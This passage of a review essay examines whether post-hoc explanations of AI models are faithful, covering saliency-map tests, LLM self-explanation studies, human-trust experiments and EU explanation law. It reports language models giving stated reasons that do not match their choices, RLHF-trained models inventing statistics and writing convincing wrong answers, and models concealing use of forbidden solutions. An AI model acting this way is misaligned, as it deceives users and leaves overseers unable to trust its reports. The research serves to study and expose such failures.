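Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could produce these failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a map for a random network may mark it too. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a fixed group that included espresso. Guided BackProp passed this test because it correctly highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both halves for a random one.

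Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with occlusion, another measure of faithfulness. An occlusion test blurs parts of an image and checks whether blurring the highest-scoring parts lowers the prediction most. Guided BackProp did substantially better on it than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the weight test.

One reason lies in how researchers compare maps. A common similarity score, SSIM, contains the factor

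$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are random dots, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero as long as the variances are much larger than $C_2$. The weight test takes low similarity as a good sign, so a method that draws random dots passes with an excellent score while revealing nothing about the model.

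Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, changing the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map will leave it blank before and after the change. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it is a weaker defence of Guided BackProp, because its maps hardly changed even after the lowest layers had become random too. Yona and Greenfeld's espresso example is better evidence that Guided BackProp can respond to what a network has learned.

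Researchers still use the weight test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scrambles every layer and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a given task.

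Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 feature attribution methods on eight image networks without using the randomization tests. They found that rankings from older convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, the design that now dominates computer vision. GradCAM and a variant of it usually scored highest on a test of whether the map pointed inside a box drawn around the object. A finer measure, based on the object's exact outline, showed that most of this advantage arose because the box was too easy to hit. GradCAM's good results from 2018 are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a current network.

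### Visualizations and examples

Viewers who saw dog faces in a network's visualizations had to infer from them how the network handles ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that visualizations can be deliberately falsified. They added a few units to a network, including one that could tell photographs from the artificial images produced during visualization. The altered network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, but the researchers could make its visualizations show any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa.

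Geirhos and colleagues then tested networks that nobody had tampered with. If a visualization of a "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, feeding it back into the network should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processes visualizations largely along different paths from photographs. They conclude that visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, though they still consider them useful for exploring a network. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a visualization is reliable without already knowing a lot about the network.

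One could also apply the weight test to explanation by example, by scrambling the network and checking whether it still retrieves the same similar cases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a related test on language models. The explanations they tested start from the passages that most strongly activate one unit, not from the cases nearest to a new input. The units come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many parts, each active on only a few words. Another language model reads the passages and writes a description of the unit, which scores well if it helps predict which words activate the unit.

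In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of units scored about as well when the model had random weights as when it was trained. Units from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained models became more abstract in later layers. A description such as "responds to the word *river*" can be correct for either kind of model, so a high score does not show that the description captures anything the model learned.

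### When a language model explains itself

The Frogger explainer was a separate network with no information about how the agent chose its moves. Most people now encounter post-hoc explanations as text from a chatbot. When a chatbot explains its own answer, the same language model produces both the answer and the reasons, so information about how it reached the answer could in principle affect the explanation. If the model writes the reasons first, they can also influence the answer, and the explanation is then not strictly post-hoc.

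Nothing guarantees that the model uses this information. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model writes an explanation by the same process that produces any other text, without access to a record of how it reached its answer. Developers also train these models to be coherent and helpful, which favours plausible reasons, so Lipton's worry about explanations tuned to please people applies directly.

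Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that older tests of faithfulness suit language models. In a common test, researchers delete the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. But a model may still predict a review's sentiment without any of the words that express it, and removing a comma can change an answer. Other researchers have planted a misleading hint in a question and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Such tests become less informative as newer models stop following the hints.

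### Predicting the second answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that does not depend on tricking the model. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. A second language model, the observer, sees the question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should reveal the first model's criteria and so improve the prediction.

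For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than three years, while Sonnet 4.5's emphasized her low salary and junior position. The second question described a similar employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. Observers predicted both answers correctly when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

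The increase in the observer's accuracy is the simulatability gain. (Lipton's "simulatability" is something else, namely that a person can work through the whole model.) An observer who is already right 95 percent of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

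If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is $0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30$, so the explanations have removed 30 percent of the observer's errors. A gain of zero means the explanations do not help, and a negative gain means they make predictions worse.

In January 2026 Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five language models as observers. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000. In these six, the two cases in a pair differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars.

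Explanations helped observers predict the answers of all 18 models. The normalized gain ranged from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 percent for a small Gemma model, and GPT-5.2 reached 35 percent. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, and no explanation could help an observer predict that variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limits the gain to 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for another. The actual gains for these two models were about 35 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

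Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help an observer, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family explained | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
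| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations did better than those from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, which counts against the strongest form of Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument. But explanations from other models still provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. An outsider's plausible guess therefore does nearly as well as the model's own account, and only the small difference between them is evidence of self-knowledge. This does not make the explanations unfaithful, since models that give the same answer may well have the same reasons.

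Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the second answer wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 8 percent of cases for the largest models and up to 15 percent for the smallest. The definition does not require the observers to have been right beforehand, so the explanation may not have caused all of these errors.

In one of the driving dilemmas, a car with failed brakes can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that both options kill four people and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the women were in the car and the men were crossing, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after citing a similar principle.

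The men die in both versions, so the choices fit a preference for sparing women, not the stated principle. Each model answered each question only once, so the change in answer within a single pair could be random. The dilemmas also had the lowest average normalized gain of any dataset, at 6 percent compared with 43 percent for diabetes. For one Gemma model the gain was −30 percent, so observers would have done better without its explanations.

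### What a gain in prediction measures

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth also recruited 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, with and without its explanation. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

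Each accuracy figure rests on about 700 predictions, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is small. Some explanations misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly thought it settled how GPT-4 would judge police officers. Language models in the same study gained about 15 to 30 percentage points in accuracy, but their predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, when two coin tosses would match half the time. Results from language models therefore do not show how much an explanation helps people.

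Language models can also predict well while making little use of an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied a different test, in which the observer predicts how a model sorts texts into categories. Observers given only the task and the category names scored above 70 percent on several datasets. On one task, describing the category "dentist" with words about professors led to the same average score as describing it with words about teeth.

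Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting the accuracy that observers achieve without the explanation. But that baseline is flawed because their observers too often expected the second answer to differ from the first. When the two answers were the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation, and 12 to 20 percent of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues see this reduction as a useful correction, but it also means that an explanation can raise the score by making the observer expect the same answer again, without identifying the right reason. The two strongest observers, which wrongly predicted a change least often, gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

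An explanation can also score highly by naming a stand-in for the real reason, as with race and prior arrests. Mayne and colleagues take their cases from real records, in which related features tend to change together. They note that the employee data contain no executives with low salaries, for example. Suppose a model uses only salary to predict which employees will leave but explains its answers by job level, and in every test case the junior employees have low salaries and the executives have high ones. An observer who correctly predicts 70 of the model's 100 second answers without the explanation could predict all 100 with it. The normalized gain would be 1, which Mayne and colleagues equate with perfect faithfulness, even though the explanation names the wrong feature.

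An example of a low-paid executive would expose the mistake. Mayne and colleagues have a reason to leave such cases out, since changing one feature at a time can produce nonsense, such as a cancer patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. But changing two features at once can hide which one mattered. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job did not. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, and the pair cannot show which of the two changed the prediction.

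## Studies of people who read explanations, and what the law asks for

Researchers and language models judged most of the explanations in the tests above. Lipton warned that post-hoc explanations can mislead people, and in the studies closest to that warning, readers act on an explanation by approving a model or accepting an answer.

### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani cite Lipton among those who had argued that explanations can lead people to trust a bad model. They proved that an explanation can match every decision a model makes and still be wrong about which feature the model uses, then tested whether such explanations change what people decide. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students voted most often to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

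Each of 41 students then saw either the model's real rules, which used race and gender but neither of the favoured facts, or one of three explanations. The students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the favoured facts | 98.9% | 10% |
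| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the favoured facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations reproduced the model's decisions almost equally well, so fidelity cannot account for the difference in trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In their written reasons, the students mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

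The groups were small. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give their sizes, but 9.1 percent is one person in 11. No division of 41 people into four groups produces all four percentages, so one or two answers may be missing. Even so, the jump from 10 to 70 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. The step from 70 to 88 percent could be, since it may only be the difference between seven people in ten and seven in eight. The study is therefore good evidence that leaving out an objectionable feature increases trust, but weak evidence that adding popular ones increases it further.

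The second row of the table counts in favour of post-hoc explanation. Students who read an explanation that mentioned race and gender rejected the model about as often as students who saw its real rules.

Six students who had not taken part in the main experiment could use software to examine the model, for instance to see how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. A sample of six is too small to measure an effect, and examining a model this way helps only people who think to check the right feature.

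Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, including Lipton, found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that highlighted words can lead readers to think a gender-biased model ignores gender.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

In both of these experiments the researchers set out to mislead. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied something closer to everyday chatbot use. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Few participants could solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

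The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four also saw a different kind of text: an argument that the answer was right, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces before answering), or a summary of that trace. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers, and how often participants said the text helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

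| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures do not support "not informative". One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4, so readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the reasoning trace, acceptance of wrong answers did not rise. They also write in their introduction that these explanations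 significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their results, however, false trust was highest, at 47.3 percent, when participants saw no explanation.

Their significance tests cannot settle this, because each compares some group with the group that read arguments for and against, and none compares one-sided arguments with no explanation. A rough calculation from the percentages, treating the roughly 100 judgements behind each as independent, puts the increase at 14 percentage points for right answers, give or take 13, and 4 points for wrong answers, give or take 14. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant made several judgements.

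Palod and colleagues made 12 comparisons on accuracy and acceptance, and two reached the usual threshold for significance. Readers of one-sided arguments accepted more wrong answers than readers of two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and people who saw no explanation judged less accurately than readers of two-sided arguments (p = 0.032). In a simpler comparison in the paper's appendix, the accuracy difference could be anywhere from −2.6 to +17.0 points, a range that includes zero. Two-sided arguments look promising, but groups of 25 people are too small to establish that they work better.

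The advantage of two-sided arguments also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same but the AI were right 90 percent of the time, readers of one-sided arguments would judge about 71 percent of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided arguments about 66 percent. The two groups would do equally well if the AI were right about 64 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because people might trust a better AI more, but a 50 percent error rate favours whatever makes readers doubt the AI.

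The helpfulness ratings bear more directly on Lipton's concern. Participants most often said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. The argument could not have shown them this, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it from only the problem and the answer. Like the Frogger explainer, DeepSeek V3 had no information about how the first model worked. A developer who chose the explanation users rated most helpful would have chosen the one-sided argument.

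### Training on approval

Chatbot developers do something similar on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes answers more convincing without making them more correct.

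In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge the answers, with access to the story and up to three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes per program. Training barely improved correctness, but it raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs.

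After training, the model also misled the judges more often. When it was trained with one reward model, they accepted 65.1 percent of its wrong answers about stories, up from 41.0 percent before training. They accepted 47.9 percent of its wrong programs, up from 29.6 percent. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that looked relevant, whereas the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical. The trained model's faulty programs tended to pass the few simple tests that the judges wrote and to be harder to read.

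In a follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the story results. They examined the original code and found that training had used only about the first 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story, out of several thousand. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the stories, so it could reward a correct answer only by luck. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

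They then repeated the experiment with full stories, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers stand by their claim. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents, and that many companies also shorten their training texts.

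Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so they do not know whether the improved model's remaining errors were more convincing than before. They also found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The programming evidence therefore holds up better, although it comes from 10 students.

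The two sets of results are compatible if approval training improves answers that graders can check but otherwise improves mainly the arguments. Graders usually cannot check a model's description of its own reasons, because the text does not show what the model did internally.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested that case with reward models in place of human judges. They gave a small language model mathematics problems and solutions that it was not supposed to use. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by 15 points, so the model was using the solutions far more often than its responses disclosed. Before selection, the same replacement lowered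 accuracy by 18.8 points, so the experiment shows more clearly that the concealment persisted than that it grew.

A second task gives better evidence that selection made the problem worse. The model had to fill in a missing pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a person's profession. Selection by the reward model increased the effect of the profession on stereotyped answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but admissions rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information. This lets the grader check the explanation, much as the full story had let the grader check the answer.

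### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case on that phrase, C-203/22, was about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), the phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer the information the GDPR requires, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to do.

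In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". Malta's data protection authority notes that, under the ruling, the person must also be able to understand which of their personal data was used in the decision. Handing over a complicated formula does not meet this standard. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender could check this by rerunning the application with changed data, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

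An unfaithful explanation should fail under this ruling, however plausible it is. A lender that decides by postcode but tells an applicant that income was the reason has not described the procedure it applied. High fidelity would not obviously make such an explanation lawful, since the misleading bail explanations had high fidelity too. This is an inference from the Court's wording, because the case concerned a company that had explained too little, not one that had offered an approximation. A simplified explanation can still be lawful, since the Court wants explanations that people can follow.

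Enforcement is the harder problem, because the ruling sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. It therefore leaves open Lipton's question of how anyone could prove that an explanation was not "merely appeasing". The applicant sees the explanation but not the model. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The regulator or court can then compare the explanation with the model, but only once there is a dispute.

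Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, for example in credit or employment, a further right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An explanation that named the wrong main factor would hardly qualify. But a bank might truthfully say that a credit score decided the matter without explaining how the model arrived at the score, so Article 86 may require less explanation of the model than the GDPR does.

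The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems under Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, the new date is 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a delay to Chapter III does not automatically change its date. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in Chapter III, so one could argue that nobody can use the right before the end of 2027.

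### When the explainer's interests oppose the reader's

These laws put the duty to explain on the organisation that made the decision. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail in such settings. A rejected loan applicant wants grounds for contesting the decision, while the lender wants it to stand. The lender also chooses the explanation method and its settings, and the applicant cannot run the model to check the result.

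The lender can benefit from this without lying. In the court example, one standard way of calculating SHAP attributed the model's output entirely to race, while another attributed it equally to race and prior arrests. A company accused of racial bias could publish the second result and cite a respected method. It would be selecting among defensible explanations, as Lipton described, with a reason to prefer one of them.

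A developer looking for errors in their own model has no such motive, so the same method can be useful in a laboratory and unreliable in a dispute. The argument is also weaker where a regulator can query the model independently or a false explanation carries a serious penalty. It identifies an incentive and an opportunity, but how often companies act on them is an empirical question.

The studies described here tested law students, graduate students, high-school graduates and hired evaluators, not judges, regulators or legislators at work, so they do not show officials being misled. Pruthi and colleagues warn only that malicious practitioners could mislead regulators. Dun & Bradstreet is not an example either, since the Austrian court faulted the company for giving too little information, not for deceiving anyone with a convincing explanation.
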